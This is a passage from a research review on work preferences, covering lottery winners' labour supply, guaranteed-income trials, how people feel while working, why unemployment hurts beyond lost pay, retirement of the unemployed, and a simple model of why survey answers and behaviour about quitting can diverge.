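Kaplan also asked only about the periods just before and just after the win, but many people take longer to decide. In the first full year, the Massachusetts winners cut their earnings only about half as much as they did later, so an early survey would have missed some who were going to leave work.

Surveying only winners can also lead to the opposite mistake of attributing ordinary retirement to the prize. The Massachusetts players who had won $5,000 or less were 53 on average. In the year before their win, 69% had some earnings, and six years after it, only 57% did. Hardly any of them could have retired on a prize that small. A survey that didn't use them as a comparison group would have counted those who retired as people who stopped working after winning the lottery.

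The American surveys support Harpaz's trust in the lottery question on the broad point that most winners keep working. They are too weak to show whether the true share is, say, 70% or 85%, and "stayed in work" includes people who halved their working hours.

### Guaranteed-income trials

A guaranteed income is more like a small pension than a jackpot, and governments can test it directly. In the early 1970s, several American trials randomly assigned families to versions of a *negative income tax*, which gives a family with no earnings a guaranteed sum and reduces the payment as the family earns more. Imbens and colleagues cite a review by the economist John Pencavel in which the trial estimates for American men range from earning 29 cents less per dollar of unearned income to earning 2 cents more. Estimates from nonrandomized studies of men range more widely, from 70 cents less to 8 cents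 more.

The trials were closer to true experiments than any lottery, but they tested something more limited. The payments were fairly modest and lasted three to five years. Someone who knows that her income will stop in three years has good reason to keep her job, so Imbens and colleagues doubt that the trials show how people would respond to a permanent change. Families also dropped out. And because the payment shrank as earnings rose, the schemes reduced both the need to work and the reward for it, which makes the effect of the money hard to isolate.

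Lottery prizes may be a better guide to how people would respond to a permanent income. The average prize in the American tax records was worth about $8,000 a year after tax for the rest of the winner's life, and most proposals for a universal basic income in the United States have been for $6,000 to $12,000 a year. But a lottery winner's friends and colleagues don't receive the money. If everyone did, wages and taxes would probably change, and time off might be more attractive if friends had it too.

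### How many people stop working?

Most of these winners still needed a wage. The median prize in the American tax records, after tax and after sharing with a husband or wife, was about $44,000, or $1,900 a year for life. With a prize that small, even people who hated their jobs would have stayed, so it is no surprise that most winners were still at work.

The share of American winners in work fell by 3.7 percentage points for each $100,000 of extra wealth. Those who stopped working accounted for about half of the fall in American winners' wages, because each gave up a whole salary. In Sweden, people who stopped working accounted for about 40% of the fall. The Swedish drop of 1.3 hours a week is therefore an average across some winners who stopped completely, others who cut their hours and probably many who changed nothing.

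People close to retirement were more willing to stop working. Among Americans aged 62 to 64, about 43% would have spent at least a year out of work without the money, and each $100,000 they received raised that share by about five percentage points.

Some American winners who kept working used the money to change the kind of work they did. An extra $10,000 a year made them about two percentage points more likely to move to an employer that paid lower wages and about two points less likely to move to one that paid more. Golosov and colleagues suggest that these winners were giving up pay for better conditions. Winners were also slightly more likely to start a business that made $15,000 a year or less, but no more likely to start one that made more. Some of these may have been businesses they had long wanted to run. Swedish winners, however, were no more likely to change employers, and their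 income from self-employment fell.

The best evidence on people who no longer needed the money comes from the 43 biggest lottery winners in Massachusetts. They received $160,000 a year on average, about nine times what they had been earning. The share with any earnings fell from 70% in the year before the win to 33% six years after it. Among players with tiny prizes, it fell by 12 points over the same period. So about 25 in every 100 big winners seem to have stopped working because of the prize, or around four in ten of those who would otherwise still have been earning.

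That is a lot more than the few who left after modest prizes, and more than Kaplan's one in four millionaires. But 43 people are a very small sample, their average age was 50, and big winners were the least likely to answer the survey. Even so, most of those who would otherwise have been working apparently kept working, though most people would consider their income enough to stop.

Suppose the woman who longs to stop working inherits $100,000. If she behaves like the average American lottery winner, she will most likely still have a job five years later, perhaps with shorter hours or a less demanding employer. If she inherits several million, her assistant should be much less sure that she will keep working. Her remark about longing to stop may then be better evidence than her twenty years of full-time work, because she needed the salary during those years.

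## How do people feel while they are working?

Many lottery winners stay in work, yet in the largest study of how people feel from moment to moment, people were less happy while working than during anything else except being sick in bed. Other studies have found that people are more absorbed at work than in most of their free time, yet more likely to wish they were doing something else.

### Two ways to ask about a moment

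How people say they feel about an activity in general can be very different from how they feel while doing it. *Just how miserable is work?* (Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parents, who say that they greatly enjoy time with their children but rate particular episodes of it among the least pleasant parts of the day. Researchers therefore measure *momentary affect* by asking about particular moments.

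One way to measure how people feel while working is to prompt them at random times. In the mid-1970s the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and a graduate student, Suzanne Prescott, gave people pagers that went off unpredictably, according to Claremont Graduate University's *Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi*. After each signal, people filled in a form about what they were experiencing. Random prompts sample dull and exciting activities in proportion to the time people spend on them, and people don't have to recall how they felt. But the prompts are disruptive, and people may ignore them when they are busy or in a bad mood.

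The other method is *day reconstruction*, which Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) introduced in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast, commuting or writing a report. For each episode, they note when it began and ended and what they were doing, and rate how they felt. *As cold as a fish?* explains that they first write a private diary of the whole day so that they don't concentrate on the most memorable events. The method takes only one sitting, but it relies on memory.

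In the 2004 study, 909 employed women reconstructed a working day. They reported more negative feelings during work than during any other activity, and fewer positive feelings than during any activity except commuting.

### A million answers from British phones

Bryson and MacKerron (2013), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, used random prompts on a much larger scale, with data from Mappiness, a British smartphone app. At each prompt, users moved sliders, scored from 0 to 100, to show how happy, relaxed and awake they felt. They then reported who they were with, where they were and which of 40 listed activities they were doing. Rating their feelings first gave users less chance to base the ratings on what they thought of the activity.

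Between August 2010 and September 2011, about 21,000 people with jobs answered 1.3 million times, an average of 63 answers each. This was enough to compare each person's working moments with their other moments. Comparing different people would have been misleading, since those who work a lot may be more or less cheerful to begin with.

People were about 8 points less happy while working than at other times. The drop was 5.4 points after accounting for other things they were doing at the same time, such as drinking coffee. Bryson and MacKerron describe the effect as a fall of 7% to 8%. Only being sick in bed lowered happiness more, by 20 points. Queueing lowered it by 3.5 points and commuting by 1.5, while sex raised it by 14. People were also about 9 points less relaxed at work.

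Where people worked made a large difference. People were about 3 points less happy when working alone at home, and 6.5 points less happy when working alone at their workplace, compared with being alone at home and not working. But people who were at their workplace and not working were also 4 points less happy, so most of the extra unhappiness seems to come from being there, or from its being the kind of day when people go in to work.

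People who worked in the company of friends were about 6 points happier than those who worked alone, and those who worked in the company of a partner were about 4 points happier. Colleagues made almost no difference, perhaps because the app didn't distinguish them from bosses. The women in the 2004 study disliked time with their boss but were much happier with other colleagues. Among the app's users, chatting while working cancelled the whole drop in happiness.

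Working between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on a weekday lowered happiness by 5.4 points. Working between 6 and 8 a.m. lowered it by about 3 points, and working in the evening or at the weekend lowered it by about 8 points.

Two-thirds of the app's users were 35 or younger, compared with 29% of British adults, and the users' median household income was about twice the national figure. Bryson and MacKerron argue that richer people tend to have better jobs, so work may feel even worse to everyone else. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, because users in the two lowest income bands minded working less than those in the middle.

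They conclude that work "really is a disutility", much as Jevons thought when he called it a pain-cost. The data show that people feel worse while working, but it is less clear that work is unpleasant in itself. When the researchers compared moments at which people were equally relaxed, the drop in happiness shrank from about 8 points to less than 1. Most of it may therefore be stress. (This calculation could also go too far, since people set the two sliders seconds apart and a bad mood would lower both.)

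The comparison also covers only the free time people have now. Someone who stopped working would have another forty hours a week to fill, and probably wouldn't spend them all on activities as enjoyable as going to the theatre. Watching television raised happiness by 2.6 points, which is still far better than work, but the sixth hour may be less enjoyable than the first.

### Why other studies make work look better

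Biskup and colleagues combined 59 studies of how employed people felt during and outside work. On average, positive feelings were about as strong at work as outside it. Negative feelings were stronger at work, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is about the same as the difference in negative feelings between watching television and playing board games.

The result is milder partly because "positive feelings" includes more than happiness. In studies that asked about happiness, people were less happy at work, just like the app's users. But they were also more interested and alert at work, and averaging all these feelings hides the differences.

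The results also depend on which hours researchers compare with work. Studies that compared work only with the evening afterwards found more positive feelings at work, possibly because people were tired by the time they got home. The British app also prompted people at weekends.

Work also looked worse in day-reconstruction studies than in studies with random prompts. Biskup and colleagues suggest that people recalling yesterday's work partly report their general idea of work, which may be more negative than their experience that day. This is tentative, because there were only eight reconstruction studies and the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers removed outliers. The suggestion also can't explain the app's results, which came from random prompts. But if it is right, an assistant that asks its user every evening how work went will get a more negative picture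 than one that asks during the day.

### Absorbed in work but wishing to be elsewhere

*Flow* is Csikszentmihalyi's term for being so absorbed in a demanding activity that one loses track of time, while still feeling in control. He first studied it in people such as climbers, dancers and surgeons. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, then looked for it in ordinary life by prompting 78 workers at random times for a week. They counted a moment as flow if the activity was challenging and the person felt skilled at it.

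The great majority of flow moments came at work. Whether people were in flow affected the quality of their experience more than whether they were at work or at leisure, on every measure except relaxation and motivation. But people were more motivated in leisure, however good or bad the experience was. At work, they more often said they wished they were doing something else.

Psychologists call this the *paradox of work*. Someone could report being absorbed and skilled, then say a few lines later on the same form that they wish they were elsewhere. Because both answers are self-reports from the same person, we can't explain the conflict as a gap between words and behaviour or a difference between people. A system that learned from the first answer might schedule more work for that person, while one that learned from the second would schedule less.

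Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre offered two explanations. People may judge what they want by the social convention that work is something to get away from, instead of by how they feel. They may also be bad at organising their free time, and spend too much of it watching television.

In *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, Engeser and Baumann (2014) suspected that the problem was partly in the measurements. Participants in the 1989 study were never asked directly whether they felt absorbed. Jobs usually demand more skill and pose more challenges than leisure, so work would score highly for flow even if nobody was absorbed in it. And when people say whether they would rather be doing something else, they can compare their current task with the best alternative they can think of, so a man who enjoys writing a report may still prefer to be on a date.

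Engeser and Baumann prompted 100 employees seven times a day for a week and measured flow with ten questions about the experience itself. The table gives average scores out of 7. "Tension" is their measure of feelings such as stress, nervousness and worry.

| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure, such as sport or seeing friends | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
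| Passive leisure, such as television or resting | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Obligations, such as housework and travel | 4.71 | 4.97 | 2.91 |

Work still ranked first for flow, just ahead of active leisure as a whole, but last for happiness. Sport and creative hobbies such as painting, gardening and playing music scored higher than work on both. An office worker who wishes she were gardening may therefore be right that she would enjoy it more, and we don't need social convention to explain her wish.

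Work's small lead over active leisure in flow disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much people felt was at stake. People felt more flow but less happiness when the stakes were high. This makes sense if people concentrate harder when they are worried about making a mistake.

Work can be absorbing and still be something people would rather not be doing. Flow isn't itself an emotion, as *Capturing Flow Experiences in Everyday Life* points out, and neither flow nor happiness is the same as wanting to continue. A surgeon in the middle of a difficult operation could accurately report that she is completely absorbed, too tense to be happy and looking forward to going home. The British app measured happiness but not absorption, so its low score for work doesn't contradict the 1989 study.

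### Will AI take over the enjoyable parts?

An average for "work" also hides differences between tasks, and AI may change which tasks people are left with. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks on a five-point scale, for example on how happy each task made them feel or how free they were to decide how to do it. To cover 10,131 tasks, they then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, answer the same questions as if it were a worker in each occupation. They used a patent-based index to identify the tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up.

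Tasks that AI was more likely to affect, such as an art director's first layout or an actuary's table of disaster probabilities, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom than less exposed tasks. The less exposed tasks scored higher for meeting people in person, responding to their emotions and building relationships. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that tasks which workers associate with agency or happiness may be disproportionately exposed to AI.

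The differences are small, at 0.13 of a point for happiness and 0.11 for freedom. For comparison, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by 1.1 points on average, though the workers disagreed with one another almost as much. In the human ratings alone, exposed tasks still scored higher for happiness and freedom, but the result for creativity did not hold up.

The workers also rated these tasks in general, not while doing them. Like the parents who say they enjoy time with their children, they may feel differently when a deadline is near. Workers may also keep some of the tasks that are exposed to AI, though the work may change. An art director who uses AI to produce ten rough layouts may enjoy choosing among them or miss drawing the first one herself.

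### What momentary affect leaves out

Sliders for happiness and relaxation don't measure meaning or pride. Bryson and MacKerron note that people are positive about paid work when they reflect on the value of their lives, even though they feel worse while doing it. A teacher who marks essays on Sunday evenings might report low happiness every time her phone prompts her, but be very proud when her pupils pass their exams. If she feels that pride for only a few hours a year, random prompts will probably miss it.

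Momentary affect may also be a poor guide to what people will choose. Bryson and MacKerron mention evidence that people act on how they remember an experience, especially its most intense moments and its end, more than on how long the pleasant or unpleasant parts lasted. A week of dull afternoons that finishes with a success could make someone keener to continue than the hourly scores would predict. (Whether affect should count as what a person wants is a separate question.)

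Work can also affect how people feel when they aren't working. It may leave someone too tired to enjoy the evening, or make a free Saturday feel precious. When each moment is rated separately, both effects show up in the scores for leisure instead of the score for work. Engeser and Baumann tested whether flow at work made people happier in whatever they did next, and found no sign of it. But their prompts were about two hours apart and they recorded only 130 moves from work to leisure, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

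Biskup and colleagues found that people who feel good at work usually feel good outside it too. The feeling may carry over from one to the other, or some people may be cheerful wherever they are. Studies of people with jobs can't show how their evenings and weekends would feel without a job, which is one reason researchers have also used day reconstruction with the unemployed.

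## Why does unemployment hurt beyond the lost pay?

Workers rate their working hours among the worst of their day, yet people who lose their jobs become much less satisfied with their lives. Lost income explains only part of the fall, and researchers disagree about the rest. Retired people are a useful comparison because they don't work either and are mostly content.

### How much less satisfied are the unemployed?

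In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2020) analysed a British survey from 2014 and 2015 in which people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. People with jobs averaged 7.6 and unemployed people 6.2. Adjusting for differences such as age, education and marital status reduces the gap to 1.2 points, and adjusting for household income as well reduces it to 0.9. Income therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the adjusted gap.

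The gap was wider in Germany, where Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009) interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 people who had been out of work for at least a year for *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*. The employees averaged 7.1 and the unemployed 4.6. After adjustments for income, health and other differences, the gap was still 1.25 points. In the same data, doubling household income was associated with only about 0.4 of a point more satisfaction. At that rate, an unemployed person would need more than seven times the income of an otherwise similar employee to be equally satisfied. That multiple is unreliable as a literal estimate because it lies far outside the range of ordinary incomes, but it suggests that lower current income doesn't explain the whole gap.

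Some of what looks like a non-monetary loss after adjusting for income may be fear about future money. Surveys usually record current income, and two households with the same income this month may have very different prospects. The one on benefits may be worrying about the rent in March, while the one with a steady salary can book a summer holiday.

Both surveys also compare different people at a single point in time, and unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs. Panel studies avoid this problem by following the same people for years. According to Hoang and Knabe's review of them, life satisfaction drops when people lose their jobs and stays low for as long as they are out of work, although people get used to many other misfortunes.

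It is less certain whether the damage outlasts unemployment. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), four Google DeepMind researchers review research on groups who don't work or don't need to. They describe an American study that used newer methods and cast doubt on any lasting "scar". A German study then applied the same methods and found effects that lasted at least five years after people found new jobs.

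Plant closures provide a further check, because when a whole factory shuts, workers lose their jobs whatever their temperament. In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues describe, workers who lost their jobs this way had a 79% higher death rate in the year it happened, and the rate was still 11% higher twenty years later. Suicides, fatal traffic accidents and deaths from alcohol-related disease all rose. These figures include the effect of lost income, so they don't show how much of the harm is non-monetary. But Denmark's generous welfare system makes it unlikely that poverty explains all of it.

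Money matters more where the safety net is weaker. In another study, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Having wealth beforehand protected the Americans but made no difference to the Europeans.

### A worse life but not a worse day

Knabe and colleagues also asked their German interviewees to reconstruct the previous day. For each activity, people rated four positive feelings, such as "relaxed", and four negative ones, such as "stressed", from 0 to 10. The average of the positive ratings minus the average of the negative ones is the *net affect* of that activity. A person's score for the whole day weights each activity by the time it took:

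A_i = Σ_j h_ij × A_ij

Here A_ij is person i's net affect during activity j, h_ij is the share of the waking day person i spent on j, and A_i is person i's score for the day.

The weighting matters a lot because employees spent more than a third of their waking hours at work, which had the lowest net affect of all their activities, at 2.7. The unemployed felt worse than employees during almost every activity that both groups did. They scored 4.4 while watching television, against 5.3 for employees, and 5.0 while eating, against 6.2. But they spent no time at work and nearly twice as long socialising as employees. Knabe and colleagues call the difference in feelings during the same activities the *saddening effect*, and the difference in how the groups spent their time the *time-composition effect*.

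To measure the two effects separately, the researchers imagined employees who kept their usual timetable but felt as the unemployed did during every activity except work. Their score for the day would fall from 4.23 to 3.78. The unemployed actually scored 4.24, so how they spent their time fully offset the saddening effect.

The British survey used a simpler measure, in which people rated how much they enjoyed each activity on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows both sets of results. The German weekend figures cover Sundays only.

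| | Germany: employed | Germany: unemployed | Britain: employed | Britain: unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Average day (net affect or enjoyment) | 4.23 | 4.24 | 5.29 | 5.47 |
| Weekday | 4.00 | 4.14 | 5.19 | 5.45 |
| Weekend | 5.58 | 4.68 | 5.54 | 5.54 |

German employees had much better Sundays than unemployed Germans, but in Britain the two groups enjoyed their weekends equally, and Hoang and Knabe found no clear saddening effect there. Unemployed Britons enjoyed volunteering and training more than employed Britons did, while for most activities the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The sample included only 123 unemployed people, so the study could easily have missed a modest saddening effect. When the researchers compared people with the same income and the same working hours that day, which is roughly a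 comparison with employees on a day off, the unemployed enjoyed the day slightly less.

*Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment* (Krueger and Mueller, 2012) found that unemployed Americans enjoyed leisure less than employed Americans did and felt sadder over an average day. Their sadness fell when they found work. Dolan and colleagues later used the same national survey and found no difference in emotional wellbeing between the two groups.

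In *Replication*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) reran both analyses and traced the disagreement to how each team had defined employment and which feelings it had counted. The unemployed seemed sadder and in more pain, but the other emotions didn't show the same pattern. An unemployed person may therefore enjoy the day as much as an employee does but also feel more sadness. Researchers will see a difference if they look at sadness alone, but not if they add the feelings together.

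Knabe and colleagues argue that unemployed people can be dissatisfied with their lives but still enjoy their days because they judge the two differently. They judge their lives against what they hoped for, and most keep hoping for a job however long they have been without one. During lunch with a friend, they are mostly thinking about the lunch.

The researchers also mention a possible *focusing illusion*, in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever a question brings to mind. Being asked about life as a whole may remind unemployed people of a problem they hadn't been thinking about. If so, the question itself causes part of the gap in life satisfaction. It can't cause all the harm, because the Danish death rates don't depend on survey answers.

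### Is it the structure or the money?

In the 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that had lost its industry in the Depression. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman there who longed to return to the factory and said it was "not only for the money".

Jahoda later argued that a job has one intended benefit, pay, and five unintended ones. It gives the day a structure, brings people into contact with others, provides status and identity, keeps them regularly active, and involves them in a purpose larger than their own. She thought unemployment is distressing mainly because people lose these five benefits.

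David Fryer, another psychologist, thought Jahoda had underestimated the effect of losing money. Being short of money stops people from planning ahead and acting on their plans, so they lose control over their lives. Fryer argued that this loss of control causes most of the distress.

Fryer's and Jahoda's accounts make different predictions about someone who leaves work with a secure income. If Fryer is right, she should be fine, because she can still plan and pay for what she wants. If Jahoda is right, she will still lose the structure, status and purpose of her job unless she finds them somewhere else. The difference matters a good deal to the woman who tells her assistant that she longs to stop working.

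Creed and Macintyre compared Fryer's and Jahoda's accounts in a survey of unemployed Australians. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain was the best single predictor of poor wellbeing, which favours Fryer's account. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted wellbeing, as Jahoda's account suggests, but social contact and regular activity did not. Chan and colleagues conclude that both accounts are needed.

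This is weak evidence for either account, because the survey questioned each person only once. Depressed people may feel more financial strain on the same income and find it harder to structure their days. The survey also included only unemployed people, so it can't show how much of the gap between them and people with jobs either account explains.

The result on social contact does fit other evidence. Chan and colleagues cite European studies in which unemployed people saw their friends and family as much as others did, or more, but took less part in clubs and outings that cost money. In the German diaries, the unemployed averaged an hour and 42 minutes of socialising a day, against 53 minutes for employees. Losing a job may still deprive someone of their colleagues' company, but it doesn't usually leave people alone.

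### Cash or paid work in a refugee camp

A better test would give some people money and pay others the same amount to do a job. Hussam and colleagues did this with 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in Bangladesh, where the law barred them from formal employment. Only 11% had worked in the previous month.

The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three arms for eight weeks. People in the control arm received 50 taka a week, about $0.60, for answering a short survey. Those in the cash arm received 450 taka a week for the same survey. Those in the work arm earned 150 taka a day and worked three days a week on average, so they also received about 450 taka a week. Four times a day, they marked on a sheet of pictures what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours per working day.

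The main outcome was an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction. Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from no effect, although 450 taka was more than twice the average participant's savings. Work reduced depression severity by 0.24 standard deviations. A year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15.

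The exception was life satisfaction, which rose significantly in both the cash and the work arms, so work's advantage over cash was clearest in the other measures. This matters for comparisons with Germany and Britain, where the evidence for a non-monetary loss comes mostly from life satisfaction.

The experiment gives little support to structure, contact or activity as the reason work helped. The researchers gave some workers a calendar of all their working days and told the others their schedule week by week. The calendar made no difference, though all the workers had some structure with or without it. Workers had only slightly more conversations than people who received cash, and the workers who had been most idle beforehand gained no more than the others.

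Status within the family changed more. The researchers asked people to rank themselves against the family member they most respected. Men ranked themselves higher when they had work and lower when they received cash alone. Men's depression also improved with work and got slightly worse with cash, while women's improved with both. The men may have felt ashamed to live on a handout when their families expected them to provide. This is a guess, because the researchers did not randomly vary what the job meant to anyone's family.

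### Would they work for nothing?

After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues unexpectedly offered the workers one more week. They used a procedure that rewards people for naming the lowest wage they would truly accept, and about 70% were willing to work for nothing. They then offered these people a small fee to answer a survey instead of working. In the published version, 66% of the employed would forgo cash payments to keep working unpaid. In the working paper, 55% turned down the largest fee, 200 taka.

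This is unusually good evidence of a revealed preference because the workers had done the job for two months, they knew what they were giving up, and nearly all who said they wanted the extra week completed it. People answering the lottery question, by contrast, have to imagine both the money and the life that follows.

But the workers may have had other reasons to accept, such as hoping that the charity would hire them again. To test this, the researchers gave half the participants a certificate they could show to other employers, and it had no effect on wellbeing. Six weeks later, the former workers were also no more likely than people in the cash arm to expect a job.

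Gratitude is harder to rule out. The researchers had explained that they were short of funds and couldn't pay everyone the old wage, so working for nothing may have felt like doing them a favour. Someone who would give up $2.50 to do a week of light work also might not give up much more, or keep doing so for a year.

The study does not show that most people would work unpaid. It recruited only people who had not worked for two weeks and were willing to work for two months, so it left out anyone who was content without a job. At the start, 78% of the participants met the screening threshold for depression. They could not leave the camps freely, and the men spent about two and a half hours a day completely idle. They were choosing between a few hours of useful activity and more time in the camp, while a British office worker who takes a day off can go to the theatre.

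The job was also much easier than most, with about seven and a half hours of work a week, no heavy labour and a kind employer. The first few hours of work in an empty week may do a person a lot of good even if the fortieth hour in a full one does not. Hussam and colleagues call their result a "proof of concept" and warn against applying it to other jobs and places. It shows that some people value work for more than the pay, even when they are very poor, but not how much someone with a full-time job, savings and a passport would miss working.

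### What changes when the unemployed retire?

Retirement helps separate the effect of not having a job from the other effects of unemployment. Chan and colleagues report that more than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, wellbeing changed little for about 70%, fell and then recovered for 25%, and improved steadily for 5%. Not having a job therefore can't be enough by itself to make people miserable.

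Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, looked at people who were already unemployed when they retired. These people had no job before retirement and none after it, and their income and daily routine changed little. What changed was what other people expected of them. The researchers describe this with the idea of *identity utility*, the satisfaction people get from living up to the standards of their social group:

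I(working age, employed) = I(retirement age, not employed) > I(working age, not employed)

A jobless person of 60 loses identity utility (I) by falling short of what society expects, while a jobless pensioner does not. The theory therefore predicts that retiring will make unemployed people more satisfied and leave employees about as satisfied as before.

German panel data from 1984 to 2009 show that unemployed people become more satisfied with their lives when they retire. The blog post *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (Marginal Revolution, 2014) quotes a news summary that puts the rise at about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, twice the boost that newlyweds get. After adjusting for income, the gap in life satisfaction between unemployed and employed people was 0.9 points in Britain and 1.25 in Germany. If the figures are at all comparable, no longer being expected to work removes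 perhaps a quarter to a third of the non-monetary loss.

Even that share may not all come from social expectations. Retirement also ends repeated rejections and the search for work, which unemployed people in both Germany and Britain rated the worst activity of their day. A pension may also feel more secure than a benefit that depends on looking for a job. Fryer could fairly say that people feel better once they can plan again.

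Some details do support the explanation from norms. The rise was larger for men, who, as Hetschko and colleagues note, usually face more social pressure to have a job. British research that Chan and colleagues cite also found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, or many people in the same region, are unemployed. If only money worries mattered, unemployment should hurt more in such regions, because jobs are harder to find there.

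Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel (2019), in *Increases in wellbeing in the transition to retirement for the unemployed*, found a similar rise across twelve European countries. They followed 2,163 people who retired between two survey rounds. Life satisfaction rose among the unemployed, mostly catching up with that of people who had retired from a job. It didn't change significantly among homemakers and people who were too ill to work. This fits the explanation from norms, since others may not have expected these two groups to work. But neither group was looking for jobs, so relief from job hunting could also explain why only the unemployed gained.

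### Does it matter who made the choice?

Between 20% and 30% of workers feel they were forced to retire by an employer, an illness, a relative who needed care or something similar. Chan and colleagues report that these people are in worse mental and physical health than willing retirees, after adjusting for earlier health and income. Similarly, in one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

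The table sets these groups side by side.

| Group | Did they choose to be without a job? | Do others expect them to work? | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | No | Yes | Much less satisfied with life than employees |
| Unemployed people who retire | Sometimes | No longer | Life satisfaction rises |
| Willing retirees | Yes | No | Mostly the same as before retirement |
| Forced retirees | No | Usually not | Worse than willing retirees |
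| Mothers at home who want a job | No | Varies | Worse than working mothers who would rather be at home |

Forced retirees do badly even though few people expect them to work, so violated norms can't be the whole explanation. Lack of choice seems to do harm too. But this evidence is imperfect because people usually report whether they chose to retire only after they have done so, and those who are unhappy in retirement may be more inclined to remember being pushed. Lack of choice also isn't always harmful, since Hetschko and colleagues found that unemployed people gained even more from retirement when it wasn't their own decision. They seem to have welcomed an end to unemployment regardless of who decided on it.

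Measures of life satisfaction also miss some of what people lose when they stop working. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that retirement speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, which a contented retiree may not notice. People also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, though those who leave exhausting jobs with little freedom often gain some. Volunteering seems to help, and studies of older adults have found benefits from as little as an hour a week. But healthier and more sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which may explain part of the benefit.

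Chan and colleagues wrote their review to ask what would happen if AI did much of the work people are now paid to do. They conclude that money alone, such as a universal basic income, would be "highly insufficient" because it would not replace the other benefits of work or protect people from the stigma of not having a job. But they excluded trials of basic income, so this conclusion rests on what happened to other groups. They also point out that the stigma may depend on how many people lose their jobs. If AI replaced only some workers, they would face the same disapproval as unemployed people do now, but if it replaced most workers, people might stop expecting one another to have a job.

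The woman who longs to stop working doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. If she saved enough and resigned, she would have a secure income and would have made the choice herself, like a willing retiree. But she is in her forties, and for another twenty years people would keep asking her what she does for a living. Chan and colleagues list people who save hard to retire early among the groups that still need study. Until someone studies them, her assistant has little basis for predicting how she would feel. The figures for the unemployed would be a poor substitute, since they come from people who want a job and can't find one.

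## Do words and behaviour about work contradict each other?

Words and behaviour about work contradict each other less than they seem to. A man can truthfully say in a survey that he would leave his job for a guaranteed income, then win the same income in a lottery and stay at work. The survey and the lottery give him different options, so the same preferences can lead to different choices. Even after correcting for this, behaviour isn't a reliable guide to what people want, because people also stay in jobs out of habit, social pressure or a wrong idea of life without a job.

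### One person, two offers

Suppose a man earns $40,000 a year and values money by its logarithm, so a given percentage increase is worth the same to him at any income. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 is as good as going from $40,000 to $80,000. He would also gain an amount d from not working, which is what he would enjoy about being free minus what he would miss about his job apart from the pay.

In the survey by Jacobs, workers considered an income that they would receive only if they quit. If the man's offer is $30,000 a year, he accepts when

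ln(30) + d > ln(40), so d > ln(40/30) ≈ 0.29

Now suppose he wins $30,000 a year for life instead. He keeps the prize whatever he does, so he has $70,000 a year if he works and $30,000 if he doesn't. He quits only when

ln(30) + d > ln(70), so d > ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85

If d is 0.5, he would quit for the survey's guaranteed income but keep working after the win, because quitting costs him $10,000 a year in the survey and $40,000 a year after the win. A pollster would count him as wanting to stop working and a tax office would count him as not wanting to, though his preferences never changed.

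This doesn't depend on the logarithm. Anyone who likes having more money has a stronger reason to stay after a win, because a winner who quits gives up a whole salary. The logarithm does affect how large a prize it takes. Someone who would quit for a guaranteed share s of his salary would quit after a win only if the prize paid at least s/(1 − s) times his salary every year. For a salary of $40,000:

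| Lowest guaranteed income he would quit for | d | Yearly prize at which he would quit |
|---|---|---|
| $24,000 (60% of salary) | 0.51 | $60,000 |
| $28,000 (70%) | 0.36 | $93,000 |
| $32,000 (80%) | 0.22 | $160,000 |
| $36,000 (90%) | 0.11 | $360,000 |
| $40,000 (100%) | 0 | No prize is large enough |

The median prize in the American tax records was worth about $1,900 a year, so nobody in the table would quit after winning it. People for whom extra money loses value faster would quit after smaller wins. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of income, the man who would leave for 80% of his salary would quit after winning about $62,000 a year instead of $160,000, but most winners get far less than either amount.

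His answer also depends on whether he has to leave all work or only this job. A man with a d of only 0.1 wouldn't give up work for $30,000. But if the offer only required him to leave his present employer, he could take the $30,000, find an equally pleasant job at $25,000 and have $55,000 a year. He would accept at once, but that wouldn't show whether he wants more free time.

Now suppose the man with a d of 0.5 can cut his hours to any fraction of full-time, and each hour off is worth the same to him. He would stay full-time until his prize reached $40,000 a year, work half-time at $60,000 and stop working at $80,000. If his employer allowed only full-time work, he would stay until the prize reached about $62,000 and then leave. So with a prize of $60,000, his employer's rules would determine whether he worked full-time or half-time.

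### Jobs that come with fixed hours

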